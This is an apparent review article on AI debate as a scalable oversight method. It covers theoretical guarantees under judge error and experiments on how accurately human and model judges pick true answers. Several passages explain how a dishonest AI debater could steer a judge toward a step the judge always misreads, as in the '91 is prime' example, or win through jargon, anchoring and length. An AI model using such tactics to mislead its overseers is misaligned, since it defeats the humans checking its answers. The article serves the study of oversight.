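In a debate about the sum of a long list of numbers, as with counting primes, Alice should state a total for each half so that Bob can say which one is false. But early in training, the judge has no reason to trust Alice's totals, so she gains nothing by giving them. Late in training, the judge may have learned that the first debater is usually right and therefore discount objections, which leaves little to stop that debater from starting to lie.

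Christiano, one of debate's inventors, answered that the judge should assume a debater could have defended any statement that the opponent left unchallenged. The judge would then reward splitting the list, because any total that Bob didn't challenge would be treated as defensible. Christiano accepted that the assumption is false early in training. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, preferred that the judge keep giving an honest opinion, and that the debaters first train on human debates to make up for the lack of early feedback. Both approaches still need a judge who can recognise a good challenge.

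### Why the worst case matters

Debaters are rewarded for being honest throughout only if honesty raises their win rate on every kind of question they can tell apart. Suppose honesty raises a debater's win rate by 80 percentage points on nine questions in ten and lowers it by 10 points on the tenth. Honesty then raises the win rate by 71 points on average, but a debater that can tell which questions are which will win most often if it lies on the tenth.

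Debaters can also influence which points the judge has to decide. One judge might err at random on 5% of points, while another errs on only 1%, always of the same recognisable kind. No strategy can push the first judge's error rate above 5%. But if a dishonest debater can steer every debate to the kind of point the second judge gets wrong, that judge will be wrong every time, and so much worse to train with despite the better record.

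In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving distinguishes the questions people normally answer from those that trained debaters bring to them. The two may differ greatly, so a low error rate on the first is little evidence of a low error rate on the second. Debates that repeatedly split a question into smaller ones give debaters many opportunities to steer the judge toward questions the judge is likely to get wrong. Developers can see from the debaters' behaviour which questions reach the judge, but they need the right answers to know how often the judge is wrong.

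Honest debaters search too, which raises s. In the digit experiment, the honest debater won far more often than the classifier's accuracy on random pixels would suggest, even though Irving and colleagues let the liar try all nine false digits and counted a win for the liar if any of them worked. When the liar no longer had to commit to a digit in advance, the honest debater's win rate fell from 88.9% to 74.4%, still above the classifier's accuracy on random pixels. A judge's average accuracy can therefore underestimate the honest debater's chances as well as overestimate them.

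Theorists set different standards for debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a set of rules as successful if every equilibrium gives correct answers to almost all questions. That may be enough for low-stakes work, where an occasional error does little damage, and Buhl and colleagues limit their safety argument to such work. It is not enough if a single wrong answer could be disastrous and a debater can recognise a chance to give one.

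*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a stronger guarantee for questions that debaters can break down without making the answer too sensitive to small errors. Under its rules, honesty is a debater's best strategy on each individual question, whatever the opponent does. But the proof takes the human's judgements as given, so if the judge systematically misreads a point, the rules preserve the misreading.

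## How much judge error can the theory of debate absorb?

Most proofs about AI debate, including that of Li and colleagues, assume that human judgements are correct. They model the human as an oracle, which in computer science means a black box that answers any question in a single step, and limit how often the judge may consult it. Only some recent work allows for a chance that the human gets a check wrong. The theory can tolerate random error well and small biases within limits, but it offers almost no protection when the judge consistently misreads one kind of step.

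### Checking one step of a long computation

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) begins with a model that drafts laws or contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage has to be right, but experts can't read a whole contract for every training example.

The protocol treats the review of the contract as a long computation that sometimes calls for human judgement, for example on whether a clause is ambiguous. Alice writes out every step, including the judgements she expects a person to make. Bob either accepts her work or names one step as wrong. The judge checks only that step, so the number of human judgements stays the same however long the contract is. The protocol also allows cross-examination, in which separate copies of a debater answer questions without seeing each other's answers, which makes it harder to lie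 consistently.

The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it saves work for both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs little more computing power than the task itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited power. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) pursues the same efficiency with one AI system instead of two, again for computations that consult an oracle.

All this works only for reasoning that people could have checked themselves, given enough time. It also rules out confusion by definition, because an ambiguous clause counts as harmless in the model if people would read it that way.

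People often disagree, so a second version of the protocol lets the oracle answer yes with some probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks whether caffeine helps students learn and wants to exclude studies with clear flaws. Alice excludes one study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would call it flawed. If Bob objects, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

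In this version, a debater counts as honest if it predicts the raters correctly. Suppose the study is sound, but three-quarters of raters misunderstand its method and think it is flawed. A debater that says 0% because it knows the study is sound fails the check, since the answer that passes is 75%.

### How much bias fits inside the proof

The second version also requires that the computation not be too sensitive to individual judgements. If the chance of a yes shifts by at most ε on every question put to a person, the chance that the whole computation ends in a yes has to shift by less than K × ε, where K is a fixed number for that computation.

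Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this condition to prove their theorem, but we can also read it as a margin for human error. Suppose ideal judgements would lead to the right answer at least two-thirds of the time. If real people's probabilities are all within ε of the ideal ones, the computation will still reach the right answer more often than not, as long as ε is below 1/(6K). People can therefore be off by almost 17 percentage points on every question if K = 1, but by only 0.17 points if K = 100.

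K can easily be large. For example, a contract might be acceptable only if each of its thousand clauses passes. If each clause passes with probability 99.99%, the contract passes about 90% of the time, but at 99.9% it passes only about 37% of the time. A shift of 0.09 percentage points in each judgement moves the result by more than 50 points, so K is at least roughly 600.

The margin depends on the judge's error rate on the worst question, not the average across questions. A judge who misreads one kind of step 90% of the time has an ε of 0.9, even if they are perfect on everything else, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

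Random disagreement is easier to handle, but it still takes many human judgements. The protocol guarantees the honest debater only a 60% chance of winning a debate, but repeating the debate independently about 130 times and taking a majority vote raises that to 99%. The number of judgements does not depend on the length of the computation, but it grows with the square of K. Even with K = 1, the protocol as written would take about 20 million judgements to settle one disputed step, because it estimates the raters' probability to within a fraction of a percentage point. These constants are suited to the proof rather than to practical use, and a computer-checked version of the theorem uses different ones.

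The debaters also have to predict human judgement very accurately on any question, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may be too much to ask. They leave open what happens when the oracle is wrong on some questions, either random ones or ones an adversary could have picked.

### Twenty-three bits

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect in a debate to reach the right verdict.

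A computation might be written as a circuit of about a million gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads 20 bits to identify that gate, which is enough to number a million gates, and three more to get Alice's values for its output and two inputs. The judge then checks whether these three values fit the rule for that type of gate. Doubling the size of the circuit adds only one bit to what the judge has to read.

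If a circuit of size s can compute the answer to a question, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits to decide the debate. No protocol can do much better when the answer depends on every bit of the input, because the judge must then read at least about log n bits for an input of n bits. The problems that debate can settle with the judge reading a number of bits proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with some fixed advice for each input length.

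In the circuit protocol, the judge is a machine that never misreads a bit, and no step depends on human judgement. A person who reads each bit correctly 99% of the time would read all 23 correctly only 79% of the time. A mistake in the first 20 would send them to the wrong gate, where they might find no error and side with Alice. Rereading would fix most mistakes like this. But the logarithm only measures how much the judge reads, so a judge could read the disputed step correctly and still not understand it, as with the four lines about functors. Rereading wouldn't help in that case.

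### One mistake in a million

The debate about counting primes shows how a dishonest debater could use a single systematic error. There are 78,498 primes up to a million. Suppose the judge can classify every number up to a million except 91, which the judge takes for a prime. (It is 7 × 13.)

Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below one million. Each time she splits the range, she gives the true count for the half without 91 and a count that is one too high for the half with 91. Bob has to challenge the count for the half with 91, because her other count is true. After about twenty splits, they are arguing about whether 91 is prime, and the judge sides with Alice.

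This judge is right about 999,999 numbers in a million but decides the debate wrongly every time. A judge who erred at random on 1% of numbers would make ten thousand times as many mistakes, but Alice would win only about 1% of debates with the same lie. Alice can hack the first judge without eloquence, just by choosing where to put the error.

A proof that treats the judge as an oracle defines the correct answer by the judge's rulings, so a mistaken ruling does not count as a failure. If the judge rules that 91 is prime, the correct number of primes below one million becomes 78,499 under that definition, even though 91 is 7 × 13 and the true number is 78,498.

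Asking more people helps only if most of them would answer correctly. If 60% of people thought 91 was prime, a majority of nine people would be wrong 73% of the time, and a majority of 101 people 98% of the time. It would work better for Bob to say that 91 is 7 × 13 and ask the judge to multiply. This works because the judge's mistake has a short refutation that the judge can follow, which a mistake about functors may not have.

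### A person who can get a check wrong

Zhang and colleagues study a simpler situation than debate, in which one AI system defends a claim and a person, who may make a mistake in a check, decides whether to accept it.

Suppose an AI system has drawn up a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser lists the requirements this claim implies, for example that Lee's two sessions don't overlap. In each round the organiser picks a requirement at random, asks the AI system for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. The organiser rejects the schedule if any check fails, and counts each passed check as evidence for it.

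How much evidence a pass provides depends on two numbers. A correctly performed check passes a false claim with probability at most q, and the person performs the check correctly with probability at least c. In the worst case, every botched check passes. The chance that a false claim passes one round is then at most:

*p = 1 − c × (1 − q)*

The organiser starts with an evidence score of 1, divides it by p after each pass, and accepts the schedule once the score reaches a threshold. A threshold of 20 limits the chance of accepting a false claim to at most 5%.

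The first theorem states that a false claim reaches the threshold with probability at most 5%, whatever the AI system answers. A false claim's score cannot rise on average, because it grows by a factor of 1/p with probability at most p and otherwise drops to zero. A score that starts at 1 and does not rise on average has at most a 5% chance of reaching the threshold of 20.

The second theorem concerns true claims. If an honest AI system answers a question adequately with probability a, a true claim survives each round with probability at least a × c. If the organiser has time for all the rounds needed, the claim's chance of acceptance is at least the product of these bounds over those rounds.

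If a schedule violates one of its 20 requirements, a random check misses the violation 95% of the time. With 59 checks, the chance of missing it every time falls to 4.8%, provided the organiser never passes a bad check. But if the organiser wrongly fails 1% of sound checks, a schedule with no conflicts gets through all 59 only 55% of the time. If the organiser also wrongly passes 1% of bad checks, the formula requires 60 checks. If the AI system also fails to answer adequately 1% of the time, the second theorem guarantees a true claim only about a 30% chance of being accepted.

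Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but also gives a true one another chance to fail. If the organiser is willing to reject up to 20% of true claims, a judge who wrongly fails 1% of sound checks can make at most 22 checks. Keeping out false claims takes 59, so no number of checks meets both targets. To accept 95% of true claims over 59 checks, the judge could wrongly fail only about one sound check in 1,150.

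For a list this short, the organiser would do better to check all 20 requirements once. If the organiser never passes a violated requirement, this would certainly find the violation. It would also accept a sound schedule 82% of the time. Random checks are more useful when any false claim fails a large share of them. They are a poor way to find a single flaw in a long list. An opponent like Bob can name the violated requirement, so that the organiser needs only one check.

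The matrix example in Zhang and colleagues' paper is a best case for random checks. To confirm that one table of numbers is the product of two others, a person could redo the whole multiplication or run a quick random test that catches a wrong product at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues assume that the person gets the full multiplication right 93.8% of the time, so they might accept a false product 6.2% of the time. Five quick tests, for the same total effort, lower this to 3.3%, and the person still accepts a true product at least 91% of the time. The result depends on Zhang and colleagues' guess about how taxing each task is. If the full multiplication were half as taxing, it would also meet the 5% target.

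### What repetition can't fix

If the organiser's mistakes are random, repeating each check removes most of them with little extra work. If the organiser makes each comparison three times and goes with the majority, an error rate of 1% per comparison falls to about 0.03% per check. A true schedule then passes all 59 checks 98% of the time instead of 55%.

Suppose the organiser reads 12:15 pm as a quarter past midnight, and one of the 20 requirements involves a session at that time. Comparing the entries three times gives the same wrong result each time. If the misreading creates a conflict that isn't there, the organiser will reject a sound schedule 95% of the time, because that is how often 59 random draws include that requirement. If the misreading hides the schedule's only real conflict, the organiser will accept the false schedule every time.

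This doesn't contradict the first theorem, because c has to hold after the organiser has drawn the requirement and seen the AI system's answer. For the session at 12:15 pm, the organiser has no chance of checking correctly, so the only valid value of c is zero. That makes p equal to 1, so a passed check adds no evidence. Zhang and colleagues warn against using an average for c. An organiser who measured their accuracy over the whole list would get 95%, put it into the formula and trust a guarantee that doesn't apply.

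c must also hold against any AI system, including one that tells the truth in a form that makes the check harder. Tests with human opponents may therefore overestimate c. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from giving more information faster. After coaching, human experts could tie with an AI system limited to human speed and message length. These experiments measured persuasion, not whether people perform checks correctly, but a large amount of accurate detail could plausibly affect both.

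Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model questioned another, so they did not test human judges. They also left out the random checks that the theorems need. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 deliberately defended wrong answers to science questions, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 30 of 396. On Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers unchanged but only 25% of its right ones, so its acceptance was, if anything, a slight reason to doubt an answer. Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the harder material, and further questioning wouldn't have supplied it.

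### What the safety case needs from people

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues' safety case combines debate with a guarantee that training explores enough strategies, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and "good human input". They argue that together these would solve outer alignment, which means that training rewards the behaviour developers want. Continued training during use would then keep the system close enough to that behaviour in settings where individual mistakes do little harm.

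The case needs all four ingredients. For example, prover-estimator debate addresses obfuscated arguments, but solving that problem wouldn't correct a judge who thinks 91 is prime. Good human input also has to be more than accurate on average. Buhl and colleagues worry only about systematic errors, so they need human input with no systematic errors that debaters can find and use.

Judges may also need a minimum level of ability before debate helps them, an idea that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) credits to Irving and Askell. At the least, s must exceed b. Developers cannot tell from any of the proofs whether their judges have reached that level on the questions that matter.

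*Can we trust the judge*, a forum proposal, recommends using methods from cognitive science to study how judges behave in tests of debate protocols. It also discusses a suggestion by Buhl and colleagues to train Bob against a fixed Alice, so that he gets better at finding flaws a human might overlook. This should raise s, because Bob will find better fatal objections. But if the judge's verdict is his only reward, he will learn to make bogus objections just as readily, so b may rise too.

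Irving discussed scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his pessimism about AI alignment, at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky began by saying that he expected superalignment, which means aligning AI systems far more capable than people, to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving, now chief scientist at Resolution, signalled strong disagreement.

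The mathematics lends some support to Irving's position, because the judge only has to understand a small step of the argument, and random mistakes on that step are fairly easy to deal with. It also lends some support to Yudkowsky's, because a debater far more capable than the judge would be good at finding the rare step that the judge always gets wrong. Bob can rescue the debate about primes with a single multiplication, but only because he knows what the judge gets wrong and how to correct it. None of these proofs gives developers a way to find the judge's consistent mistakes before a dishonest debater does.

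## How accurate are people who judge AI debates?

In experiments on questions with known answers, people who judged debates between AI systems picked the true answer about 58% to 88% of the time, depending on the experiment. Much of that variation comes from differences in what the judges could check and what they already believed.

### Debates about a story the judge could open

In the earliest of these experiments, people wrote the debaters' arguments. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to read science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words and argue for the true or the false answer to questions about them. With each argument, the writer chose up to three short extracts from the story. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds with the whole story. They answered some questions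 with only the story, some with the extracts as well, and the rest with both the extracts and the arguments.

The extracts improved judges' accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. On the roughly half of questions with the most tempting false answers, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the extracts, and 71.7% with the extracts and the arguments. The writers did not see each other's arguments, so neither side pointed out flaws in the other's. In a survey of 91 workers, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading.

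A second experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added rebuttals. Its 16 judges, the better half of a larger pool, had up to five minutes for each judgement. They were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% after the opening arguments and 72.2% after the rebuttals, and they abstained on 7–8% of questions. The differences in accuracy are small enough to be chance. Careless writing doesn't explain the result, since reviewers rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average and found that nearly nine in ten rebuttals responded to the opposing argument.

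A judge who can read the story can look for the answer instead of relying on the debaters, so both results are weak evidence about a judge who can't check anything alone. Some questions also asked for interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both answers to those questions were defensible.

### Hiding the story

In a study by Michael and colleagues, judges could not read the story being debated. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges could ask questions and chose when to stop. They were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. They began almost every debate giving the two answers close to even odds, and by the end they had seen only 3.5% of the story on average, through the debaters' quotations. Michael and colleagues estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some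 questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

Having an opponent made the most difference when someone was lying. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 16% for dishonest debaters. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of the consultant, who had no reason to reveal it. In a debate, the honest debater could quote that evidence.

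When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at defending false answers. When it was the consultant, judges rejected its answer 87% of the time if the answer was false, but accepted it only 74% of the time if it was true. An opponent adds little if the judge can already tell that the consultant's answer is false.

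Khan and colleagues used stronger AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo drafted each argument 16 times, and a model that had not seen the story chose the draft it rated most persuasive. The researchers picked 21 human judges from a group of 30, favoring those who agreed with one another and explained their verdicts well. These judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions and were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60% on a separate set of questions. Judges did no better when they could question the debaters.

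Some of the remaining errors came from the honest debater. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the debates their judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence when it was needed. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the honest debater's poor choice of quotations contributed to 67% of the wrong verdicts, and an inattentive judge to 25%. Better debaters could fix the choice of quotations, but they could do less about the 26% of wrong verdicts where the true answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations.

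Khan and colleagues also compared debaters of different skill, using language models as judges. Judges were right more often when the debaters were more persuasive, because extra skill helped the honest side more than the dishonest one. More persuasive consultants, however, made judges less accurate. Human judges also did worse when weaker models debated. These results are encouraging because developers can select debaters for persuasiveness without knowing any true answers. But the selection in this study was mild, since the models only chose among drafts and revised them, and nobody trained them to win.

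### What verified quotations contribute

Judges relied heavily on quotations that the software had verified. When Khan and colleagues surveyed their judges partway through the project, 13 of the 16 who replied said they mostly used quotations to decide.

Khan and colleagues also ran debates without the quotations, again with a model as judge. Accuracy fell because a dishonest debater could lie more easily. When debaters instead presented quotations but no arguments, accuracy rose above its level in the normal debates, so the debaters' arguments, on balance, helped the dishonest side. Parrish and colleagues had found a weaker version of this pattern in people, who gained from the extracts but not from the arguments about them.

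Verifying quotations has limits even in debates about stories. It can confirm that a sentence is in the text, but it can't show that the debater left out the next sentence, which might reverse its meaning. Judges also have to pay attention to which quotations are marked as verified, and Khan and colleagues found that model judges sometimes accepted quotations marked as unverified despite instructions not to. In debates about other subjects, the evidence may be harder to quote. A mathematical argument might need a computer to run the calculation, and a model may make a correct claim without being able to cite a source for it.

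### Removing the information gap

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiments from hidden stories to mathematics, programming, logic and questions involving images. Weaker language models stood in for the human judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers randomly assigned the consultant's side.

But consultancy is a weak baseline, and a judge who answers alone is harder to beat. Carro and colleagues, reviewing these results, note that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave little advantage over answering alone. It could even lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as the debaters. They cite a similar finding by Elasky and colleagues, whose judges saw the whole problem and the proposed solution. Debate helped those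 judges only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

Debate works better when the judge lacks information, because the honest debater can supply it. If the judge already has the facts, another step of argument may be as hard to assess as the original question. The 84% and 88% accuracy figures are therefore for people who lacked information but could understand it once they were given it.

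### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested 68 judges on COVID-19, a subject on which people already have views. Half the judges held mainstream beliefs about the disease and half held sceptical ones. They were asked to decide whether specific claims about it were true. The model GPT-4o argued both sides in three rounds, citing reference material. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions, and judges gave a verdict before and after each one.

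Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The improvements reported in the abstract, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones, are margins over consultancy. Debate itself added about seven points in each group. The margin was larger for mainstream judges mainly because consultancy lowered their accuracy from 63.4% to about 56%. The margin for sceptical judges was not statistically significant.

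The two groups began almost equally accurate, at 64.2% and 62.0% in the debate sessions. Mainstream beliefs helped little with claims this specific. One true claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical masks. Someone who is sure that masks work might reject it as an attack on masks.

A lone consultant could often change a judge's mind, whether it argued for the truth or a falsehood. Judges who started out wrong switched to the right answer 75% of the time when the consultant argued for it, and judges who started out right gave up their answer 51% of the time when the consultant argued against it. Mainstream judges who started out right were less likely to give up their answer in a debate (about 13%) than in a consultancy (36%).

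Judges were less likely to correct a mistake when they were confident in it. Of those who were wrong and at least 70% confident before a debate, only a third changed to the right answer, compared with 62% of those who were wrong and less than 40% confident. After debate, 30% of all verdicts were still wrong, on questions that fact-checkers had already settled from published research.

### Unfamiliar science

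Carro and colleagues tested people on subjects where they had weaker opinions and no text to consult. The 100 questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, such as exascale computers and mirror-image molecules. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement, and then chose again. Each person judged only one debate, so nobody could improve with practice.

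In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that it had funded research into such flights and lost interest once they proved unworkable. The honest debater pointed to Concorde, a supersonic airliner that carried paying passengers from 1976. The dishonest debater replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. A judge who remembers Concorde can dismiss this reply at once, but one who doesn't has to choose between two confident accounts with no quotation to check.

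Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who judged debates, a statistically significant gain (p = .028 after correction for multiple comparisons). In a separate group of 80 people, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy, although their confidence increased.

The percentages correspond to 38 people who were right before the debate and 53 who were right afterwards. Of the 54 who began with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one and 35 did not. Four people who had been right were persuaded to switch to the wrong answer. That left 39 people, or 42% of the judges, wrong after the debate.

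Judges' broader beliefs made a large difference. Before the main question, the researchers asked each person about the general topic, for example whether anyone had ever built a working supersonic aircraft. After debate, accuracy on the specific question rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among people who got the general question right, and from 20.0% to 44.4% among those who got it wrong. The second group improved far more, but over half of them still chose the false statement, which fitted what they already believed. To convince such a judge of the truth, a debater has to correct both the general belief and the specific one in three turns of at most 100 words.

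The main result comes from only 92 judges. Their final score of 57.6% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 47% to 67%, so this sample alone doesn't show that people did better than a coin flip after the debate. Their accuracy before the debate was also unusually low. People in two other samples judged debates in the same way before discussing them in groups. Accuracy rose by 11.0 points among 127 people in one sample and by 3.8 points among 105 in the other, but neither gain was statistically significant by itself. Across all three samples, accuracy rose from 48% to 59% among 324 people. That gain is smaller than the one in the main result, but it is unlikely to be chance.

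Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same general topic. They scored 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand. This result was not significantly better than guessing, but if the effect is real, the debate corrected some of their general beliefs.

### Language models as judges of the same debates

Most of the language models that Carro and colleagues tested knew far more about these subjects than the people did, so debate had less to add. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, the only statistically significant gain among models left to their own beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant. Two Gemini models and GPT-4o changed by about three points or less. None of the three small open models improved significantly, and Gemma-3-4B fell to about chance.

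To imitate mistaken people, the researchers also instructed models to hold a false general belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate, but GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. These figures are hard to interpret because the instructions told each model both to answer from its assigned point of view and to change its mind if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that stuck to the falsehood may just have been playing its assigned role.

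Other comparisons between people and models also conflict. Human judges beat the best model judge in Khan and colleagues' debates by 88% to 76%. In Rahman and colleagues' study, GPT-4o scored 78.5% when prompted to adopt the background and beliefs of a human judge, while the human judges scored 70.1%. Khan and colleagues' debates were about stories hidden from the judges, so a model judge had no information about the plot beforehand unless the story was in its training data. Rahman and colleagues' debates covered COVID-19, which may well have been in GPT-4o's training data. Because a model's score as a judge depends partly on its training data, it can't simply replace a measurement on people.

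Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the ability gap is moderate, so that the judge can follow the debaters but still has something to learn from them. That would fit the results for Claude Sonnet 4, which is close to the debaters in ability, and for the small open models, which are far below them. It fits the results for people less well, since they presumably knew the least about these subjects and still gained from the debates. People and models also differ in many ways besides ability, and the researchers did not vary the gap while holding everything else fixed.

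The main results with human judges are:

| Experiment | Human judges | What the judge could consult | Accuracy without or before debate | Accuracy after consultancy | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 | The story for 90 seconds, with extracts | 72–74% | Not tested | 68–72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 | The story for up to five minutes, with extracts | 74.8% | Not tested | 72.2% |
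| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 19 | Verified quotations | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 | Verified quotations | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 | Own knowledge and the debaters' citations | 63.2% | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 92 for debate, 80 for consultancy | Own knowledge | 41.3% | 48.8% | 57.6% |

### From average accuracy to the worst case

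In all of these experiments with people, the researchers chose the question and the false answer, then assigned a debater to defend that answer. The advantage of honesty, s − b, is therefore twice the judge's accuracy, minus one. This is 76 percentage points for Khan and colleagues' judges (88% accuracy), 40 points for Rahman and colleagues' (70.1%), and 15 points for Carro and colleagues' (57.6%). On average, all three sets of judges would have rewarded honesty, though the last set only weakly.

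As the debate about primes showed, a debater that can choose its falsehood can pick one that the judge is more likely than average to accept. An accuracy of about 88% over 47 questions could mean a 12% chance of error on each question, or certain error on about six of them. Khan and colleagues collected only four to eight verdicts per question in each format, too few to measure the error rate on any one question very precisely.

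The debaters assigned to lie may also have been weaker than debaters trained to lie would be. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when they had to defend a false answer. They reduced the problem by choosing plausible false answers and rewriting the instructions, but the models' training still favoured honesty. Michael and colleagues raise the same doubt about their human debaters, who may have missed dishonest strategies that would have fooled the judge, or given up too early. The honest debaters made mistakes too, so stronger debaters on both sides could raise or lower judges' accuracy.

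Carro and colleagues accept that assigning debaters fixed statements measures average performance, not the worst case. To measure the worst case, researchers would have to let the dishonest debater search through many false claims and ways of defending each, then record how often people believed the claims it chose. Michael and colleagues doubt that human debaters can search hard enough, and expect that finding the most effective dishonest strategies may require AI systems that debate well.

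## Can presentation move a judge away from the truth?

In most of these experiments, the debaters argued as well as they could, and the researchers counted how often the judge was right. Liu and colleagues at Brown University instead changed how one debater argued about a fixed set of facts and measured how much the verdicts changed.

### Detective stories retold

The debates were about four detective stories with known culprits. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears during a cocktail party. One debater accuses Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels leave dents in the thick carpet. The other accuses Colonel Barrow, whose baggy suit has large pockets. Fiona is the thief, and the heel marks are the clue. The pockets show only that the colonel could have hidden a necklace.

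Each debate had six turns, in which both sides described the scene, made an accusation and then answered the other side. A language model wrote one plain debate for each of four stories, then wrote 64 altered versions in which one side's accusation and rebuttal used one of four devices. In the anchoring versions, that side measured everything that followed against a fact from the opening. The fallacy versions contained faulty reasoning, such as a sweeping conclusion from one incident. The jargon versions put ordinary observations into technical or legal language, and the long versions added material. The side accusing the culprit used the device in half of the altered debates, and the side accusing an innocent suspect used it in the other half. Each of 369 people judged one of the 68 debates and earned a small bonus if they named the culprit.

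On average, a device moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it.

| Device | Shift towards the side using it (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

None of the four effects is individually statistically significant, since only 72 to 76 people judged each kind of altered debate. The estimates are close enough that the four devices may work equally well. Length has the largest effect, but it is the hardest to call a bias because the long versions added a second relevant reason with its own facts. A judge who gives weight to an extra reason isn't necessarily making a mistake.

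### How much 8.6 points matters

The figure of 8.6 is half the difference between how often people chose the first speaker when that speaker used a device (66.9%) and when the second speaker did (49.7%). In the plain debates, people chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time, so the devices seem to have helped second speakers a lot and first speakers not at all. Only 72 people judged the plain debates, so some of this imbalance may be due to chance.

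The judges were right only about 51% of the time, in both plain and altered debates. People who can't tell from the evidence who is guilty have more reason to go by how the case sounds, so the effect might be smaller with better judges. In Liu and colleagues' statistical model, a device multiplies a side's odds of winning by 1.44. If the same multiplier applied in other studies and only the dishonest debater used the device, the accuracy of Khan and colleagues' judges would drop from 88% to 84%. Judges' accuracy in Carro and colleagues' debates about unfamiliar science would drop from 57.6% to 48.5%, so the dishonest debater would win slightly more often than the honest one.

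Honest debaters can use the same devices, which should cancel some of the effect. They can also point out a trick, but the experiment gave them no chance to, because Liu and colleagues altered one side's turns and kept the other side's word for word. The opponent answered the accusation without saying that it rested on a fallacy or that the jargon added nothing. An opponent who could respond to the altered turns might remove much of the 8.6-point effect.

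The researchers also showed each altered debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. Jargon picked at random may therefore have a smaller effect. But nobody trained these debaters to win, and training against thousands of verdicts would select for persuasiveness more strongly than this filter did. Detective stories are written to keep readers guessing, so they may exaggerate how easily a well-told account can outweigh a clue.

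### Do judges notice?

After giving their verdicts, the judges said whether they had noticed biased arguing. In altered debates 55% said they had, but so did 49% in plain ones. Only 30% could name the side that used the device, and 11% could name the device. Judges who correctly named that side had ruled for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% among everyone else.

Spotting a device may not protect the judge. The question came after the verdict, so people who had already rejected a side may have been readier to call it biased. People who spotted a device were also no better at finding the culprit (52% against 51%), because the device was on the true side as often as on the false one, and a judge who marks down every showy argument will mark down some true ones. People who said they knew a device well followed it as often as people who didn't.

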